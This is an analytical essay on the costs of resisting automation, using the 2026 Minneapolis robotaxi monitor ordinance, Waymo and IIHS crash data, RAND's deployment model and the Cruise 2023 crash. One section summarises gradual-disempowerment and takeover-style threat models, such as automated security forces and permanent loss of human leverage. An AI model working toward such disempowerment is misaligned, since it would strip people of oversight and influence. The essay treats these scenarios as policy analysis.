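# The costs of resisting automation, and what keeping humans in the job protects

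## The case for automating and the case for keeping humans in the job

Resistance to automation is any ban, staffing rule, contract clause or refusal that keeps a human in a job a machine could do. When the machine would do the job better, resistance means that people get hurt, go without treatment or pay more than they need to. But it may also protect people, since firms and governments that depend on human work have a reason to treat humans well. Both considerations arise in ordinary local decisions, such as one Minneapolis faced in October 2026.

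Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had spent months testing cars in Minneapolis ahead of a launch when the city council voted 7 to 6 on 1 October for the Workers Drive Minneapolis ordinance. It would have required a licensed driver in the driver's seat of every robotaxi, though the car would still do the driving. The driver would earn at least the minimum wage and have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. No other US city had such a rule, according to Fox 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. The council tried to override the veto on 15 October but got seven of the nine votes it needed, as CBS News reported in *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

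The ordinance's supporters feared for the city's rideshare drivers. Council member Robin Wonsley, who helped write it, said there were nearly 10,000 of them and that they had no protection because the state legislature had passed no rules on robotaxis (Mass Transit, *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*). After the vote, she said drivers and their families are invested in the city and Big Tech companies are not. Her colleague Jamal Osman called it a choice of "local jobs over Silicon Valley" (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*). Some backers also worried that a driverless car would have nobody inside who could step in during an emergency.

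Frey's veto letter, which CBS News quoted in *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, was about the passengers. Disabled residents had testified that drivers cancelled on them because of a wheelchair or a service animal, and other witnesses feared assault by drivers. These riders want a car with nobody in the front seat, and a paid monitor would put someone back in it. Opponents of the ordinance also cited the cars' crash record, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found to be better than that of human drivers. Arguments about automation are often lopsided in this way, because drivers who lose their income know it and can come to City Hall, while passengers who would have avoided a future crash don't know that the vote affected them.

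### Forms of resistance

The Minneapolis ordinance was a human-presence rule, which requires a person to be present or sign off while a machine does the task. Waymo called it a de facto ban, with good reason, because paying a monitor would cancel the savings from not paying a driver. Even in cities that don't require anyone in the car, Waymo rides tend to cost more than comparable Uber or Lyft trips, as Fox 9 noted in *Waymo in Minneapolis*, so a monitored robotaxi would have added a driver's wage to the cost of the technology. Before the vote, it was unclear whether Waymo would withdraw. Other presence rules cost much less, such as requiring a doctor's signature that takes a few seconds and barely changes the price of a test.

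An outright ban, like the one Illinois passed in 2025 on therapy by AI, forbids using a machine for the task at any price. A contract clause, of the kind dockworkers' unions negotiate over cranes, binds only the employers who sign it and lapses when the contract does, and the employer usually gets something in return for signing. Slow purchasing, where a hospital or ministry could buy a system but keeps putting it off, leaves no document. Individuals also refuse, as when a patient insists on a human doctor or a clinician ignores the software's warning. The form of resistance affects how to count the damage, because a ban has a date and covers every use in its territory, while a patient's refusal covers only that patient, who also bears most of the consequences.

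Some cases of slow adoption don't belong on this list. Across the river, St. Paul's council voted on 14 October to study driverless cars before writing any rules. Staff will examine public transport, rideshare work, disabled riders and emergency response. The council's president, Rebecca Noecker, neither endorsed nor ruled out a monitor requirement, Fox 9 reported in *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. Waymo was not yet carrying passengers there, so a study that finishes before the company is ready would not delay its service, but one that lasts for years would be hard to distinguish from a ban.

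Other delays come from the technology itself, or from the work of fitting it into a workplace. *Must AI cure cancer?*, in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, gives the gap between what AI can do in the laboratory and what workplaces adopt as one reason to doubt that jobs will suddenly collapse. Drug development, the article's main subject, is a good example of such delays. A new medicine takes roughly 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion to develop, and fewer than one in ten candidates that enter preclinical testing reach approval. AI seems to be improving those odds, but most of the remaining years go into finding out whether the drug works. As a rough test, a delay is not resistance if it would persist even if everyone with the power to refuse said yes.

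### The cost of delay

Where people do hold a better system back, the harm that earlier adoption would have avoided is the cost of delay. Its general form is short:

$$C = (h_{\text{human}} - h_{\text{machine}}) \times U \times T$$

Here $h$ is the harm per use (such as serious injuries per million trips or missed cancers per thousand scans), $U$ is the number of uses per year that the machine would take over, and $T$ is the length of the delay in years. In an invented example for a mid-sized city, human drivers cause 2 serious injuries per million trips, robotaxis would cause 0.5 and carry 3 million trips a year, and a rule keeps them out for two years. The delay would cause 1.5 × 3 × 2, or 9, more serious injuries.

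The formula's accuracy depends on its assumption about what the machine replaces. Suppose that only a million of those trips would otherwise have gone by human-driven taxi, and that the other two million passengers would have taken a bus, at 0.3 injuries per million. The robotaxi now saves 1.5 injuries a year among the taxi passengers and adds 0.4 among the bus passengers. A two-year delay would then lead to about 2 extra injuries instead of 9, even though the car is just as safe as before.

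It also leaves out whether and when people would have adopted the machine anyway. $T$ should count only the time that the rule adds, which takes a judgement about what would have happened without the rule. The Minneapolis ordinance would have taken effect only in October 2027, so it could have caused no direct loss before then, though it might have led Waymo to put off preparing. Waymo may also send cars it cannot use in one city to another, and if cars are scarce, some of the benefit then moves instead of disappearing.

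Substitutes shorten the effective delay too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) is about the release of AI models that anyone can download, but its method can be applied to taxis. Much like the formula above, it counts a fixed loss for each year of waiting, but it also allows for substitutes that arrive in the meantime, so the chance of still having none falls exponentially. If an equally safe alternative to the delayed taxis arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, a delay of $T$ years would count as only $(1 - e^{-\lambda T})/\lambda$ years. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a two-year delay would count as about 1.26 years.

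### The structural argument for human work

Even a perfect estimate of $C$ would leave out what drivers, dockworkers or clerks contribute by being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) makes the fullest argument for including it. The title refers to a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing human participation.

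Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that large institutions mostly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have leverage, which is the influence they get without trying because institutions need their labour. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Shops stock what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and this has pushed them towards schools and voting rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to the rentier state as the exception, because it lives on oil or similar income and has less need to listen to its citizens.

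AI could then remove that need. Farming once employed 80 to 90% of American workers and now employs under 2%, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, and the farmers' descendants kept the vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. People with calculators, for example, still had to know what to calculate. A system that competes across nearly all cognitive work may leave no next sector to move into, so the farming precedent is reassuring only if AI stops short of that.

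Each step toward automation looks sensible to whoever takes it, and the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it. A wheelchair user in Minneapolis does nothing wrong by choosing a Waymo because drivers keep cancelling on her. A firm that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that does not. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety laws for human workers, but most of these requirements don't apply to software. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which increases the need for machines.

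The loss could be irreversible because people would also lose the means of undoing it. Brutal regimes of the past still needed people, who kept some influence over them, and such regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A government with automated security forces would not face that limit. On this account, a generous welfare state would not solve the problem, because a state that supports its citizens from AI profits gains leverage over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on machines does not qualify by itself.

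Kulveit and colleagues concede that the transition could bring substantial growth, and that people might keep considerable wealth while it happened. Governments that automate could offer lower crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. They also grant that limits on AI would often sacrifice value, and that the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. In terms of the formula above, a high cost of delay is a reason to expect that a rule won't last, as well as a reason to drop it.

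The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them and organise, split and reverse course. The Minneapolis vote is a small piece of evidence for this. But his objection is awkward for anyone who uses it to dismiss the danger while campaigning against resistance, because resistance is the corrective he is counting on. Kulveit and colleagues considered public opposition but doubt it will suffice, since companies enriched by automation can spend their money on influencing politics and public opinion. The dispute is over whether opposition can still win once the people opposing have lost much of their economic power, and no society has yet tested this.

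Jobs vary a great deal in their structural safety value, which is what a human role adds to keeping institutions answerable to people, apart from how well the person does the task. So none of this shows that any particular job is a safeguard. Juries have a lot of structural safety value. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #191* that their point is to check the system and protect the innocent, and that anyone who wanted accuracy would use judges. Soldiers and police are similar because they can refuse an order. A robotaxi monitor has much less, since she can stop one car but has no say over where the company operates, what it charges or what it records. If the law requires monitors, they could halt the service by striking, but they have that leverage only as long as the council keeps the rule.

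Keeping a person in the job may also preserve less than it seems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their human members defer to the AI on questions of value, the work drifts away from human values even though people still hold the jobs.

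### The claim that slowing AI costs lives

The bluntest statement of the opposing case comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, the causes of death he expected AI to fix included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. For cars, at least, there have since been serious calls for a slowdown in Minneapolis. The word "murder" adds nothing to Andreessen's argument, which is the cost-of-delay formula with the harm from the machine left out.

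The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts that harm back in. His subject is AI far beyond human ability, which he thinks could cure disease and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day without it, so he compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model people now have 40 years left on average, and success would give them 1,400, the expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death for good. If $x$ is the probability that the attempt kills everyone at once, launching immediately lengthens expected life when

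$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to one in three. Once Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some waiting often pays, typically a single-digit number of years. His preferred course in many settings is to move quickly to the capability and pause briefly before full deployment.

That 97% depends heavily on what the model includes. It covers only people alive now, and Bostrom leaves future generations for another paper. The only bad outcome in the simple version is immediate death for everybody, so a world of healthy, long-lived and powerless people would count as a success unless their quality of life were rated lower. Kulveit and colleagues worry about exactly that world, so both papers can be right given what each counts as a bad outcome. Bostrom says his analysis does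 not on its own imply particular policies, but he lists ways a pause could backfire, including rules that add bureaucracy without reducing risk, work moving to less scrupulous places, and a temporary halt becoming permanent. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads him as mostly favouring a rush and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Andreessen's view still has support at his firm, which on 1 January 2026 reposted the conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. The founders of the startup Mechanize go further on jobs. They want to automate labour completely and expect this to bring "explosive economic growth", Fortune reported. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that full automation is not inevitable and that developers can choose which kinds of technology to advance.

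The heads of the largest AI companies have moved towards caution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, including cures for "most major diseases" within five to ten years, but that "building it too fast is reckless". He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. That November, the Townhall opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) asked which diseases had been cured since Amodei's 2024 promises. It proposed that developers spend at least 75% of their computing power on serving users, and less on having AI improve itself.

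Both camps often use "slowing AI" to mean both halting the development of more powerful systems and restricting the use of existing ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) separates the two, pointing out that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow while everyone kept using the existing ones and finding new uses for them. A robotaxi rule does the reverse, leaving the most advanced research alone and restricting a car that already carries passengers in fifteen other cities. Amodei's plea for an extra year or two therefore doesn't support such a rule. The claim that delay causes deaths is also easier to test for a robotaxi rule than for a pause in training, because crashes per mile can be counted.

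## What a delay to driverless taxis costs

Crashes per mile are hard to compare because human drivers and robotaxi companies report crashes under different rules. Drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds around $1,000, and many don't report it even then. About half of all crashes go unreported. Robotaxi companies report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, whose rules until 2025 covered incidents as small as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Comparing reported crashes per mile would therefore make robotaxis look much more dangerous than they are.

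### The independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, dealt with this problem by keeping only the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed between 2021 and 2024, which came to 1,692 records according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. They removed duplicates, incidents where the automation was off or the car was not on a public road, and incidents that were not really crashes. They then judged whether a person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes. If an airbag went off, they assumed a person would have, whatever the damage. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they assumed a person would not have.

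Of the 736 crashes, 22% passed this filter. Waymo had 89 of them, Cruise had 50, and Zoox and the rest had 20. A person was supervising the car in 25 of Waymo's crashes, so 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported a rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years, so the driverless rate was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower.

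The filter relies on judgement, so the researchers may have wrongly excluded some crashes. But even if they had wrongly excluded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they kept, the total would be 128, still 37% below the roughly 203 crashes expected over 50 million miles at the human rate.

The results vary widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from a small sample, because Waymo only began limited service there in 2024. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because the cars drove a lot there. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that it may reflect differences in which crashes get reported. If San Franciscans report fewer minor crashes than people in Phoenix do, the recorded human rate in San Francisco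 is too low, and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

### Waymo's own figures

In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven over 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, or about 47 fewer. By the end of June, the total was 271 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 95%, or 55 crashes. Crashes with any reported injury were down 82%.

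Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It weights that rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes of any severity, it also raises the human count to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries this way, so that rate is, if anything, too low. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

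| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | not covered | 87% lower |

The columns count different things, since most crashes reported to the police injure nobody. Still, they suggest that Austin's 4% was probably due to chance in a small sample. Intersections account for the largest share of the reduction in injury crashes, a little under half. Over Waymo's miles, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes there, and Waymos had 15. Rear-end crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and a Waymo can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

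Waymo has an interest in favorable numbers because it needs regulators' permission to expand, and its own staff choose the comparisons. It also claims more in its marketing than its data support. In a September post, Waymo called the evidence "unequivocal" and said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. But 841 is the difference between the number of injury crashes Waymo had and the number it estimates human drivers would have had, and that estimate could be too high or too low.

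There are good reasons to believe the broad result anyway. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and anyone can download the list. IIHS analyzed the reports separately and found 81% fewer injury crashes, compared with Waymo's 82%. Both calculations depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. The serious-injury percentage is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it gets the police report, so a few more serious-injury crashes could turn up. Two more would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%.

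A comparison less favourable to robotaxis would leave out drunk drivers and old cars, since robotaxis mostly compete with sober drivers in fairly new cars. Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to compare it with taxi or Uber drivers. The closest check is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymos had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Waymos also drive some miles empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

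Weather is a bigger gap in the data for a city like Minneapolis. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so neither side of the comparison includes driving on snow. Waymo expects to open in Denver before the end of 2026, which should begin to provide that data.

### Why the miles say little about deaths

Human drivers killed 1.12 people per 100 million miles in 2015, according to testimony from the research organisation RAND. If $r$ is that rate and a fleet of merely average safety drives $n$ miles, its chance of killing nobody is $e^{-rn}$. For a clean record to rule out average safety with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%:

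$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{r} \approx 268 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo had just passed that distance by the end of June 2026. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by August, none of them Waymo's fault. In two, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown into the side of a Waymo. Average drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same miles. Waymo's record therefore looks about average if every fatal crash counts regardless of fault, as in the injury figures, but perfect if only deaths its cars caused count. Three crashes are too few to decide between those readings.

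Waymo accepts this and relies on simulation instead of publishing a separate comparison for deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those are the company's own simulations, but it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a driver that doesn't speed, drink or look at a phone. Proving it on the road will take much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* that showing a fleet's reliability on deaths and injuries could take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

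### Recalls and investigations

A car can drive dangerously for a long time without hitting anyone. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past school buses with flashing red lights, and it updated the software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo that struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school in January.

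Waymo began freeway service in 2025 and suspended it in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. In early November, three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to the public (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo halted freeway service across the country. It then filed two more recalls over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Both recalls apply to all 4,488 of its vehicles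 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and no car hit anything, so these incidents would not have changed its crash rate. But they do affect how far to trust that rate. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, and there are too few freeway miles to compare. Its cars share software, so a flaw in one car is probably present in thousands. A repair also reaches the whole fleet, which is an advantage over retraining human drivers one at a time, but the school-bus repair seems not to have fixed the problem at first.

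California's order isn't resistance to automation, because the cars had just failed at the job twice. It still allows them on ordinary streets and sets out what Waymo must demonstrate to return to freeways. The order may do some harm, since some passengers will go by human-driven car instead, but nobody can calculate how much because nobody yet knows how often a Waymo crashes on a freeway.

### What one city gives up

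On surface streets the calculation is possible. Avoiding 47 serious crashes over 220 million miles works out at 0.21 per million miles, and the newer figures give 0.20. Suppose a rule keeps out robotaxis that would have driven 20 million miles a year, which is about the pace Waymo had reached in Austin by mid-2026. The cost-of-delay formula then gives

$$0.2 \times 20 \times 1 = 4$$

serious or fatal crashes for each year of delay. On Waymo's injury figures the city would also have about 62 more crashes with an injury of some kind. The answer depends on the city, since San Francisco's streets are much more dangerous than Phoenix's. With San Francisco's rates the same miles would avoid about seven serious crashes a year, and with Phoenix's fewer than two.

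As in the invented city earlier, the saving shrinks if riders would otherwise have taken the bus. Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, whom Streetsblog cites, estimates that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. Using that ratio as a rough guide, and taking 0.21 serious crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.01 for Waymo, the yearly result for 20 million robotaxi miles looks like this:

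| What the riders would have done instead | Calculation | Serious crashes avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a human-driven taxi | 20 × 0.21 − 20 × 0.01 | 4.0 |
| Driven themselves, if 40% of robotaxi miles are empty | 12 × 0.21 − 20 × 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Half taken a taxi, half the bus | 10 × 0.21 + 10 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.01 | 2.1 |
| Taken the bus | 20 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Walked or stayed at home | 0 − 20 × 0.01 | −0.2 |

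The 40% is invented, but robotaxis do drive around empty. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The last row is biased against robotaxis because it treats walking as perfectly safe. Someone who rides instead of walking is probably less likely to be hit by a car, though they lose the exercise and put another vehicle on the street.

Whether Waymo's service reduces the total number of crashes depends on which trips it takes over, and the company's total mileage doesn't show that. If its cars crash 82% less per mile, they could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of crashes went up. But a trip that replaces no driving adds a small risk from the first mile. Waymo's argument that its service could raise the total only if it increased overall driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic,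 therefore isn't quite right.

In a city of this kind, a delay therefore means between almost zero and about four more serious crashes a year, probably in the upper half of that range if most riders would otherwise have called an Uber. That harms several people every year, but the number is small enough that a city could reasonably weigh it against other considerations, which would be harder if it were forty.

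### The national figure and RAND's model

A nationwide ban would also do only modest direct harm at first. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 210 million a year, which is less than one in 15,000 of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious crash every eight days, or about 45 a year. Average human drivers would kill two or three people over 210 million miles, so for now Waymo can't be preventing more deaths than that each year.

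The large numbers come from assuming that robotaxis or similar cars will one day do most of the driving. The best-known estimate is in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), which describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In simplified form, the lives saved in year $t$ are

$$L_t = D_t \times s_t \times g_t$$

where $D_t$ is the number of people who would die on the roads without the new cars, $s_t$ is the share of miles the new cars drive, and $g_t$ is how much safer they are than human drivers. Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, the full report he wrote with Kalra, compared three policies, which let the cars in when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver.

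In one of RAND's illustrations, people can buy cars that are 10% safer from 2020. The cars improve to 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the law keeps the cars off the market until they are nearly perfect in 2040. People trust them more by then and adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives over the long run in all of them, and over the near term in most.

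Very little of this advantage comes from the early cars themselves. About 36,000 people die on US roads each year, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). If cars that are 10% safer drive 2% of the miles, they save 36,000 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 72 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save about 26,000. Launching early saves more lives mainly because it brings forward the years when much safer cars do most of the driving. RAND's two scenarios differ by 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, which is also 26,000 per year of delay.

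So a year's delay can do very little harm or a great deal, depending on whether it holds back the whole technology. If a national ban pushed everything back by a year, the country would eventually lose a year of benefits at full scale. A two-year rule in one mid-sized city is unlikely to have that effect, because the company can keep improving its cars elsewhere and expand quickly once the rule ends. The argument from 26,000 lives a year therefore hardly applies to the city's rule, though it does apply to a national ban.

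RAND also assumed that deployment speeds up learning, because cars improve as they meet more roads, weather and odd situations. Waymo's record gives some support for this. In its first 71 million driverless miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, or 0.48 per million miles, 71% below the human rate. Its figures for June 2026 imply about 45 more such crashes over the next 200 million miles, or fewer than 0.25 per million. The human benchmark hardly changed in between, so easier routes are unlikely to explain the fall. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found a falling crash rate per mile in federal data, although the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

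The reduction in injury crashes has grown less. IIHS measured an 81% reduction for 2021 to 2024, and Waymo reported 82% in both March and June 2026. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from carrying passengers without a driver, since Waymo also learns from simulation and from test drives with a person at the wheel. The problems with school buses and construction zones suggest that more miles don't reliably fix a particular fault.

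Adoption has been much slower than in RAND's illustration, where private buyers were lining up in 2020. Nine years after the study, there are only a few thousand driverless taxis. Bans can't explain most of that gap, because Waymo has carried the public in Phoenix since 2020 and had driven only 92 million miles there by June 2026. The cars were, however, far better at launch than the 10% improvement over human drivers in RAND's illustration. Waymo's injury record already passes the 75% standard, so regulators never had to decide whether to admit a robotaxi that was barely better than a person, though they may have to for another company's cars.

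Two other things affect how much to rely on the model. During the study, Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up working on autonomous vehicles, and he had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND says that neither he nor the companies influenced the study. Despite their results, the researchers didn't recommend allowing every car that is safer than the average driver. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect, because a single bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry and lead to more deaths than a cautious start would.

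### Cruise, October 2023

Something close to that happened to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the company had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, though Cruise said it had shown them all of it. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

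The crash alone would have been a weak reason for a long suspension. A human driver caused it, and a single injury, however terrible, is little evidence about a fleet. The dragging was more serious because it exposed a fault that every Cruise car might share. The false report was more serious still. Regulators rely on companies for most of what they know about the companies' crashes, and they can't judge whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver if they can't trust the reports.

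The suspension may still have done harm. If Cruise's cars were as safe as Waymo's, some people got hurt because human drivers took over the trips, but nobody outside the company could tell. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 89 involving Waymo's, but Cruise published no mileage, so its crash rate can't be calculated. In the formula, $h_{\text{machine}}$ was unknown, and stopping the company could have increased or reduced harm. Waymo also kept driving in San Francisco, so anyone who wanted a driverless taxi could still hope to get one, which reduced the loss from the suspension.

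Waymo's crash record supports Waymo, but not robotaxis in general. IIHS cautioned that its results may not apply to other companies, or even to new places where Waymo operates. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Waymo's 271 million miles don't show how safe that car is. Cruise's failure is equally poor evidence against Waymo. A city rule that requires a driver in every robotaxi, as Minneapolis's would have, applies the same way to companies with long, good records and companies with none.

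Regulators could judge each company separately if they had its crash and mileage data, but no national rule requires companies to report miles. A state that required honest crash and mileage reports for every permit would barely delay a company like Waymo, which already publishes them, but would delay companies whose safety outsiders cannot check.

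## Cities and states that kept drivers in the car

The Minneapolis ordinance applied regardless of a company's crash record because its main purpose was to protect drivers' jobs. Wonsley, its lead author, called it a "starting place" for protecting workers, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. Unions in Massachusetts, New York and the District of Columbia have fought driverless taxis for similar reasons.

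### How the Minneapolis rule came about

Waymo began testing in the Twin Cities in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a driver in the front seat. Wonsley (2025), in *Ward 2 Updates*, complained that the company had told the mayor's office a week before the council. She compared this to the arrival of Uber and Lyft a decade earlier, which the city took years to regulate, and wanted the rules in place first this time.

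Minnesota's legislature had the first chance to write rules for driverless cars. *H. F. No. 4216* (Sencer-Mura, Lee and colleagues, 2026) would have required a licensed "human safety operator" in the driver's seat of commercial autonomous vehicles and set up a board to study the effects on labour and small businesses. It stalled in a House committee in March (KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee*, 2026). A separate bill to allow driverless cars failed when the session ended in May. Brad Tabke, a Democrat who co-chairs the House transport committee, said that Republicans wanted the industry's own wording and Democrats wanted safety guardrails, but that the two sides had come very close (CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain*, 2026).

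Four council members then proposed the city ordinance. At a public hearing in September, Maurice Washington, who had driven for rideshare companies for 12 years, asked the council not to make 10,000 drivers depend on the state. Another speaker, Shawn Stephenson, said people should be free to use any company that could show it was at least as safe as current services. A committee approved the ordinance 7 to 4 on 29 September, and the full council passed it 7 to 6 two days later. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against it, objected that its sponsors had refused to wait for a full research report.

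Mayor Frey vetoed it the next day. Besides the disabled passengers, his letter mentioned parents who wanted a safe way to send children to school. He wanted the city to regulate kerb space, emergency response, insurance and privacy, and he compared taxi drivers to elevator operators, whose job disappeared. His office also worried that the legislature might respond to the ordinance by taking away the city's power to regulate robotaxis at all. A spokesperson called it "bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

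The override attempt on 15 October failed 7 to 5. Wonsley had said the day before that if it failed, she would respond with another resolution centred on rideshare jobs, and afterwards she promised to keep going, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

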